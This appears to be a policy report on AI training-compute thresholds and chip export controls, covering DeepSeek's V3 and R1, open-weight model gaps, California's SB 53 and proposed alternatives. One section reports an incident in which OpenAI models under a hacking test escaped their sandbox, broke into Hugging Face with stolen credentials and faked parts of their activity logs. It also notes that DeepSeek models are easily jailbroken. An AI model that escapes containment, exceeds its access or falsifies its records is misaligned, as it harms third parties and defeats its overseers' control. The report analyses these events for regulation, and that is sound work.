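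Cloud companies could watch for misuse while models run. Goemans and colleagues discuss checking customers' identities, scanning some activity for dangerous content and looking for unusual patterns of compute use. Scanning raises privacy and contractual problems, and they doubt that harmful jobs would use enough compute to stand out. The 14-chip-hour job in the worked example would look like ordinary business. They suggest combining signals, so that a company inspects records only when a content warning coincides with a jump in compute use by a customer with no known legitimate reason for it.

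*Beyond Training* rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. Availability does not mean that the tools would stop a determined opponent, and the study rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings assume that a large commercial provider serves the model. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own chips, no provider can check the user, limit the number of attempts or keep a record.

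## What DeepSeek's low-cost models showed

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, combined better algorithms with long reasoning in two models. It released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters. DeepSeek also published how it trained them, so outsiders can compare their training compute with the legal thresholds.

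Nvidia's shares fell 18 per cent on 27 January, cutting its market value by $589 billion, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) attributes the fall in technology shares to R1's low prices and the training cost of about $5.6 million given in the V3 paper.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia designed with slower links to satisfy the American export rules of 2022. Slow links are a serious handicap for a mixture of experts, because chips constantly pass tokens to experts on other chips. For V3, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that does both at once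 and sent each token to at most four servers.

DeepSeek also ran most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers to save time. Rounding errors can spoil training at such low precision, so the company kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision and first tested the method on two smaller models. In those tests, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it did worse on factual knowledge in English. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that V3 came close on some important tasks but wrote that Sonnet was much better at real-world coding.

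### Turning V3 into R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first describe an experimental model called R1-Zero. They took V3 as it stood after pre-training and applied reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared the final answers with known solutions, or ran the model's code on test cases, and also checked the format. The training software then scored each answer against the other 15:

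advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero's answers grew longer as training went on, and its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

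R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model, trained it on a few thousand conversational examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. It next fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems that an earlier version had solved, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

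R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against 75.7 for OpenAI's o1. It was slightly ahead on one set of programming problems (65.9 per cent to 63.4) but far behind on a test of obscure facts (30.1 to 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek got its cost figure by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

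| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

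The V3 paper states that its total leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek what the headlines miss*, write that the total also omits staff, data and infrastructure. V3's post-training also used reasoning examples from an early R1-series model, which DeepSeek had to train first.

DeepSeek's total spending was far higher than the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run. Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth roughly $1 billion. V3's final training would use 0.6 per cent of the computing time those chips could provide in a year. Headlines comparing the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend were therefore comparing one training run with whole research programmes. The fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which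 Amodei said cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, still much more than V3.

### How much training compute V3 and R1 used

V3's parameter and token counts give

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

The chip-hours are consistent with that total. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or 10^10 chip-seconds, so to reach the total, each chip would have had to deliver about 3.3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. That is a sixth of the H800's 8-bit peak and a third of its 16-bit peak, somewhat below what Meta achieved on Llama 3. DeepSeek's paper doesn't give a utilisation figure, so this calculation can only check whether the total is plausible. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed Meta's rate would estimate 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 22 per cent too high but within the 30 per cent that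 the European Commission allows.

R1 added little compute to V3's, since its 147,000 chip-hours were about 5 per cent of V3's. The settings for R1-Zero also capped its compute by limiting the length of each answer. If all 5.3 million answers had reached that limit, R1-Zero would have written 210 billion tokens. At 10N per token, that comes to 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.4 per cent of V3's total, before counting the attention mechanism.

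Amodei pointed out that outsiders can check a downloaded model's size but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. DeepSeek would have had to understate V3's token count by a lot for this to matter, because V3 would have needed 45 trillion tokens, three times the number DeepSeek reported, to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 450 trillion to reach 10^26.

### Did the chip controls fail?

Many commentators saw the models as evidence against American chip controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes R1 as contrary to what the controls were supposed to achieve. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently.

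V3 can't be used to judge whether export controls work, because DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Heim and Huang estimate that the H800 performed about as well as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. They argue that controls take effect with a delay, once companies need to replace or expand their data centres, and that it is easier to hold back a country's whole AI industry than to stop one training run. They say AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers.

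V3's design gives the Brookings argument some support. DeepSeek worked hard to hide the delays caused by slow links between chips, which a company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do. But 8-bit training and mixtures of experts save money for any developer. Amodei also denies that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He thinks the company had perhaps a half to a third as many chips as the major American developers, which is enough to train a strong model.

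Heim and Huang also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as acknowledging a fourfold compute disadvantage. But in the quote, Liang describes needing four times as much compute for the same result, half of it because of less efficient use of data. That sounds more like a gap in methods than a shortage of chips. His complaint about the embargo on advanced chips is better evidence of a shortage.

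V3 and R1 therefore refute only a strong version of the case for controls, which held that a Chinese company could not build a model close to the best under the 2022 rules. Dean Ball likewise concluded in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t* (2025) that R1 did not invalidate the controls.

### Were the models on the existing trend?

Amodei and Heim both argued that the low cost should not have surprised anyone. Amodei guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before his January 2025 essay, so he expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a third to a quarter as much by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two in compute. Together, these estimates imply that V3 should have been about eight times cheaper than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a figure within his range,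 V3 was only about five times cheaper.

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had just campaigned for stronger controls, and both of his factors are his own estimates. Training compute provides a separate check. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 came out 21 months later and used a sixth as much. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, which would reduce it by a factor of 6.2 over 21 months. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* treats V3 as a match for GPT-4, which would put V3 almost exactly on this trend, but if V3 was as good as GPT-4o, it was ahead of the trend.

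V3 looks far more unusual when compared with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Meta had used nearly twelve times as much compute five months earlier, yet DeepSeek reported better results. Even the fastest rate in Ho and colleagues' interval would cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by only about half in that time. Meta's design partly explains the gap. It was a conventional one that uses every parameter for every token, so the model was not the most efficient that a developer could have built in 2024.

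On balance, V3 was an impressive step along an existing trend. This helps the case for chip controls, since American companies could adopt the same methods and apply them on larger clusters. Heim and Huang thought Americans should be glad that DeepSeek had used 2,000 H800s and not 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. But the trend is a problem for a fixed threshold, because more models like V3 will follow and correcting the threshold once won't be enough.

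### Did the thresholds miss a model near the frontier?

Both models were trained with less compute than any general threshold in law or under discussion. A regulator that looked only at training compute would have had no reason to examine R1, even though it nearly matched o1 in mathematics, science and programming. Guo and colleagues themselves report that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning makes such plans more workable.

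In January 2025, no threshold would yet have imposed duties on R1, so no regulator missed it. President Trump revoked Biden's order that month, and Europe's duties began in August. R1 also wasn't the most capable system in existence. Heim and Huang note that American companies keep their best models private, and Amodei described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older. R1 is therefore good evidence that a model a few months behind the best can fall well below the thresholds, but it doesn't show that the strongest models do. Nobody has shown that R1 could cause a catastrophe.

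What V3's FLOP total shows about training-compute thresholds doesn't depend on whether the chip controls failed, because the total would be the same if DeepSeek had trained the model on smuggled H100s. The reported 50,000 chips are evidence about the controls.

### Chinese models up to December 2026

DeepSeek did not keep its lead among open-weight developers. In April 2026 its V4 Pro scored 52 on a broad capability index, behind the Beijing company Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (54) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (60) (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). K3 scored 57 on a version of the same index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (*Kimi K3 reveals how a giant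 frontier AI model works*).

According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, DeepSeek caught up with R1 in early 2025 by switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies, whereas Moonshot succeeded with K3 by improving and scaling up methods that everyone already knew, with far fewer resources than its American rivals. K3 is therefore more worrying for anyone who expected a chip shortage to leave Chinese developers behind once the new methods had spread.

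Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend heavily on the test:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about four months, both on Epoch AI's capability index and on the length of tasks that models can complete.
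- For cyberattack skills the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis.
- An earlier forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

The last result suggests that public tests overstate how well open-weight models perform, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests or the questions leak into training data. Analyses also disagree about how the gap has changed over time. The forum analysis found it smallest around R1's release, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found it widest at DeepSeek's V3, at 9.8 months, and only 2.2 months at V4 Pro. Both findings can be true of the winter of 2024 to 2025, since R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI announced o1. None of the figures for late 2026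 shows Chinese developers falling years behind.

Amodei had predicted that the controls would greatly widen the gap in computing clusters. The hardware gap is now large, as the comparison between Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2 indicates, but public models have remained only months apart.

In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028 (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). By December 2026, TechNode reported, DeepSeek was using Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for a substantial share of the live traffic of its V4.1 Flash model. Serving users is easier than training a leading model, so this is evidence that China can partly replace Nvidia for inference, but weak evidence about whether it can do so for training.

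### The dispute over distillation

Another explanation for the narrow gap, given by American officials, is that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected and translated about 5,000 of o1's answers and built 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Chinese companies have since developed software to automate such work.

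A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common but can't show how much of the gap it closed, and neither side offered a measurement.

DeepSeek's papers fit the second view better, though they may not be reliable on this subject because the company has an interest in it. Guo and colleagues say that V3's pre-training data contained web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not add such text on purpose. R1-Zero learned to reason from automatic grading, without a teacher model. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so competitors had less to copy.

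The same paper shows how cheap distillation is once a developer has a teacher model's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's 800,000 examples, about 4.3 billion tokens, and reported that they reasoned better than the original versions. Training the largest, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, for three passes over that text takes about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/600 of V3's training compute. It would cost roughly $7,500 at $2 per chip-hour.

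Distillation on this scale makes both policies harder to apply. It needs few chips, so chip controls hardly affect it, and the legal totals leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. But Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and a developer that relies on it has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

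## What the legal lines caught and missed by late 2026, and what might replace them

A first filter can fail by covering too many harmless models or by missing dangerous ones. Nobody has sorted existing models into harmless and dangerous, so nobody can calculate how often either error occurs under the legal thresholds. But the number of models above each threshold indicates the burden on regulators and developers, and events in 2026 revealed some important misses.

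### How many models exceed each threshold

When negotiators settled on Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, only GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded it. By April 2025 about 30 public models did, and two had passed 10^26, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast how far these numbers would grow by the end of 2028:

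| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast starts from the total compute used for AI. In Epoch AI's database, training compute across all models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while a separate analysis of chip supply and investment projected growth of 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the slower rate three times as much weight, for a central estimate of 4.1-fold a year. They assumed developers would use 40 per cent of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. The rest would go to experiments, serving users and other work.

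They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute, and those in the next tenfold band down for about 9 per cent. In earlier years, too, each band received roughly ten times as much compute as the one below. Because the models in each band were also about ten times as large as those in the band below, each band held about the same number of models.

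This explains why a fixed threshold covers more new models every year. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release about 15 models a year in the top band, so the number above a threshold is roughly

new models per year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(largest training run / threshold)

When the largest training run is 10^26 FLOP, about 15 new models a year exceed 10^25. When it reaches 10^27, about 30 do.

The forecasts could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI's database includes only notable models, such as those widely cited or used, so Kumar and Manning think their medians are probably too low. But they also count models available only in China, which neither European nor American rules would cover. They also assume that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as they did before 2024. If better methods let companies build leading models with smaller training runs, fewer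 models will pass 10^26 than they forecast.

Even 306 models over several years would be manageable for a regulator that mostly reviews developers' own tests. The cost to developers is more controversial. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to Anthropic's draft federal bill, which treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. In an October post, partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David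 Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer singles out the biggest companies. At the speed Meta achieved on Llama 3, a training run that size takes about 7 million H100-hours, which costs $14 million at $2 an hour. Many start-ups can raise that much, and more will be able to as chips get cheaper. How much crossing the threshold hurts them depends on the duties it triggers. California's SB 53 imposes few duties on frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The objection is stronger in Europe, where the full duties apply regardless of revenue.

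### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these took far less, and some had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that cites a clarification by McCandlish.

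McCandlish gave no total for any model, so outsiders can only guess which ones he meant. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter, thought Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26 FLOP and the stronger Mythos and Fable models might be above it. If so, SB 53 covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses others that were close to the best when they came out.

Sacks's figure of 10^27 FLOP for leading models seems to conflict with this, but both statements could be true. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so some leading models could be near 10^27 FLOP while comparable Claude models are below 10^26. McCandlish is the better source on Claude because he works at Anthropic, which has the records, while Sacks gave a round number for the whole industry. Anthropic benefits from looking efficient, but McCandlish was also arguing for a rule that would cover more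 of its models.

If two equally capable models can differ tenfold in training compute, a threshold between them regulates the less efficient developer and exempts the more efficient one. This weakens Transformer's defence of thresholds, which relied on the claim that the strongest language models were consistently those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 already looked like an exception, but only according to outside estimates. McCandlish's statement is stronger evidence because it comes from a developer and covers most of a year's releases.

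Under SB 53, Anthropic does not have to publish a report on a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, or tell the state about an incident involving one. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably covers many of these models. McCandlish expects that a threshold at that level would bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that some were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

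backslashN worries that the disclosure also undermines international agreements based on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 10,000 H100s could train it in about three months, and an unmonitored cluster of that size is much easier to imagine than one of 100,000. But a developer also uses a great deal of compute on experiments before the final training run. A newcomer with 10,000 chips would need someone else to find the method first, which is exactly what publishing it would provide.

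Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that DeepSeek's models fall below the American threshold, even though the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in tests that they were far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Training compute doesn't measure the quality of safeguards, so no compute threshold would single out models whose safeguards are weak.

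According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped independent audits and removed a provision letting the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation. They also raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The gap that McCandlish described therefore results partly from a political compromise, and the state now needs a new law to close it.

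### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In summer 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with no direct route to the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software from public sites. They moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly by using stolen credentials. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board and about 700 joined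 the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. OpenAI then voluntarily disclosed its role. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He could have meant the threshold for compute or for harm. The law requires a report only if the model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and the incident is one of the kinds the law lists.

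The law's list of reportable incidents alone probably excludes the break-in. Under *California SB 53* (2025), as archived by ETO AGORA, developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the break-in apparently injured nobody, and no account puts the damage near the law's $1 billion threshold.

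The law also lists deception, which is the most plausible basis for a report in this case. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. Mission Local notes that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception of its own staff. The state would still have had to find a materially greater catastrophic risk, and its officials did not treat the incident as showing one.

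It is less clear whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the incident. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model, and developers usually keep the amount of compute used in training secret. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold had left the incident outside regulation. But he also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so his statement is weak evidence about OpenAI's models.

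OpenAI's response suggests that the definition of an incident was the main problem. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company requested two changes to the law, neither of which concerns the amount of training compute. It wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

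California's own review recommended changes of the same kind. The state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in November, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), puts three groups of recommendations first:

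- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use.
- Companies should have to report more kinds of safety incident and be able to shut down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

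None of these would depend on a new compute threshold, and standards for all AI companies would make the existing one less important. Wider incident reporting would address the Hugging Face case most directly. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, likewise recommends that California make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

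The break-in most likely fell outside SB 53 because of how the law defines an incident, regardless of the models' training compute. The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle, but lowering it to 10^25 FLOP without changing the definition would not have made the break-in reportable.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the hack. That is true only if at least one of the models met the bill's compute and cost conditions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, pointed instead to SB 1047's audits and its duty to prevent such incidents. Those requirements could have exposed weak containment before anything escaped, but they too would have applied only to models the bill covered.

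### How the proposed replacements compare

In comments on a draft of California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI, the legal research organisation LawAI suggested judging any definition of a regulated model by how well it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how easily officials can update it. The table below compares the rules using recent cases. "Yes" means that a rule would have applied to the model or its developer, not that it would have prevented harm or made an incident reportable.

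| Rule | Claude models below 10^26 | Models in the Hugging Face break-in | DeepSeek's R1 | A chemistry tool like MegaSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | No | Unknown | No | No |
| 10^25 for large developers | Those above 10^25 | Probably | No | No |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run | Not if the largest run is 10^27 or more | Unknown | No | No |
| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | Probably | Only with tests for its field |
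| Rules for companies that spend heavily on AI | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Company-wide compute accounting | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Government review of named models | If officials chose them | If officials chose them | Little practical power | If officials knew about it |

### Lower and moving thresholds

Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, and Anthropic considers that reasonable.

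Limiting the rule to large developers would answer much of Sacks's complaint if "large" means something like California's $500 million in revenue. A start-up that spent $14 million on a training run would then be exempt. The main objection is that revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, or a small company with an unusually efficient method, could train a leading model and have no duties under the rule. A fixed revenue test will also cover more companies as the AI industry grows, which partly supports Sacks's prediction that the bill would "eventually" reach much further than its authors intend.

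Better methods would also cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold within about 27 to 40 months. The 10^26 figure dates from 2023, so a cut to 10^25 at the end of 2026 would roughly restore the threshold's original coverage at the slower rate of progress, but not fully at the faster one. Legislators would have to lower it again by 2029 or 2030.

A threshold that adjusts automatically does not need repeated votes to update it. Kumar and Manning studied one that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 35. Regulators could plan for that number of models, and small companies would not be covered unless their budgets caught up with the leaders'.

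The drawback is that the threshold would rise. If the largest run is now 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks's figure suggests, a moving threshold would be at 10^26, and the same efficient Claude models would fall below it. It would also stop covering older kinds of model that were as dangerous as before. Since developers keep their totals secret, a company planning a training run might not know where the threshold was. A regulator could collect the totals confidentially and publish a new threshold each year, but it would have to trust the developers' figures or check them.

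### Testing capabilities directly

Capability tests would have identified the efficient Claude models, because the tests measure what a model can do regardless of how much compute went into it. California's 2025 expert report favoured moving in this direction. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the report criticised fixed thresholds as both too narrow and too broad. Regulators would instead consider a model's capabilities, who can use it, what they use it for and how it behaves when testers attack it. A small model that helps design malware could then face closer scrutiny than a large one used only for business analysis.

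A federal proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would turn such judgements into a common hazard scale. Government agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, following the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do, instead of outsiders arriving only after something has gone wrong. Examiners present during OpenAI's hacking test might have questioned whether the sandbox was secure.

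The main objection is that a test result can trigger duties only after the developer has trained the model and perhaps used it internally. The Hugging Face case strengthens this objection because the models escaped during a capability test. A law that required more such tests without rules for containing the models could create more chances for the same accident.

Pre-training loss would give an earlier signal. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a series of limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a certain milestone. Loss can forecast how capable a model will be after pre-training, but Kaplan notes that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. A company could therefore keep its loss below a limit while making its models much more capable.

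Someone must also decide which models to test. Requiring tests of every model would bring back the burden on small companies that Sacks complains about. LawAI, like Heim and Koessler, recommended using compute as the initial filter and capability tests as a complement. That combination misses efficient models unless the compute threshold is low, and it misses specialised models at almost any threshold.

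### Rules for companies and all their compute

Dean Ball, who had questioned compute thresholds since 2024, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should single out companies instead of models. It could select them by their annual spending on AI research and development, for example. A selected company's duties could then cover everything it does with advanced AI, including security, experiments and models it uses only internally.

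This would have covered both Anthropic and OpenAI, regardless of whether a particular Claude model took 8 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It also suits the Hugging Face case, where the danger came from how OpenAI ran a test. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already use revenue or spending to decide how heavy a company's duties are, but they impose duties only on companies that have passed 10^26 FLOP.

The main objection to a rule based on spending is that a dangerous model could come from a company that spends little. Such a rule assumes that the worst risks come from a few large firms, much as compute thresholds assume that they come from a few large training runs. It would miss a small biology laboratory, and probably a company that cheaply distilled a stronger model. DeepSeek's reported stock of about $1 billion worth of chips might put it above a spending limit, but it is based in Hangzhou, and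 an American regulator would have little power to examine its accounts.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose measuring a company's total compute instead of its spending. Their aim is to check whether companies that promise to slow AI development are doing so, but a government could use the same accounts for regulation. The method has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and who started the job. For inference, the log also records the model and, where privacy terms allow, a transcript.
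2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. It then sorts the jobs into those that could make AI more capable and those that could not, and estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

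In one example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66 per cent of its compute for research that improves capabilities. A company that is slowing down uses 20 per cent for such research and 51 per cent to serve customers.

These accounts would include most of the compute that a training total leaves out, such as compute used for failed experiments, for generating training text with other models, and for running AI agents inside the company. A developer can build a frontier model with a final training run below 10^26 FLOP, but hiding the compute it used to discover how would be much harder. The logs could also help investigators after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. They would have to be kept where the agents couldn't tamper with them, since OpenAI's agents had altered parts of their own records.

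The main objection is that the results depend on judgement. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that the category is hard to define precisely. A company under pressure could label capability research as something else or move it to chips outside the accounts. They consider these among the most worrying forms of cheating, partly because neither requires an outright lie. They think the basic method is too unreliable to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

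They suggest putting the figures first in the safety plans that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel where false statements carry serious penalties. Until then, a chief executive would have less reason to make sure the figures were right.

### Government review of named models

The US government has meanwhile begun handling advanced models one at a time. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this a licensing system in practice, although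 the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

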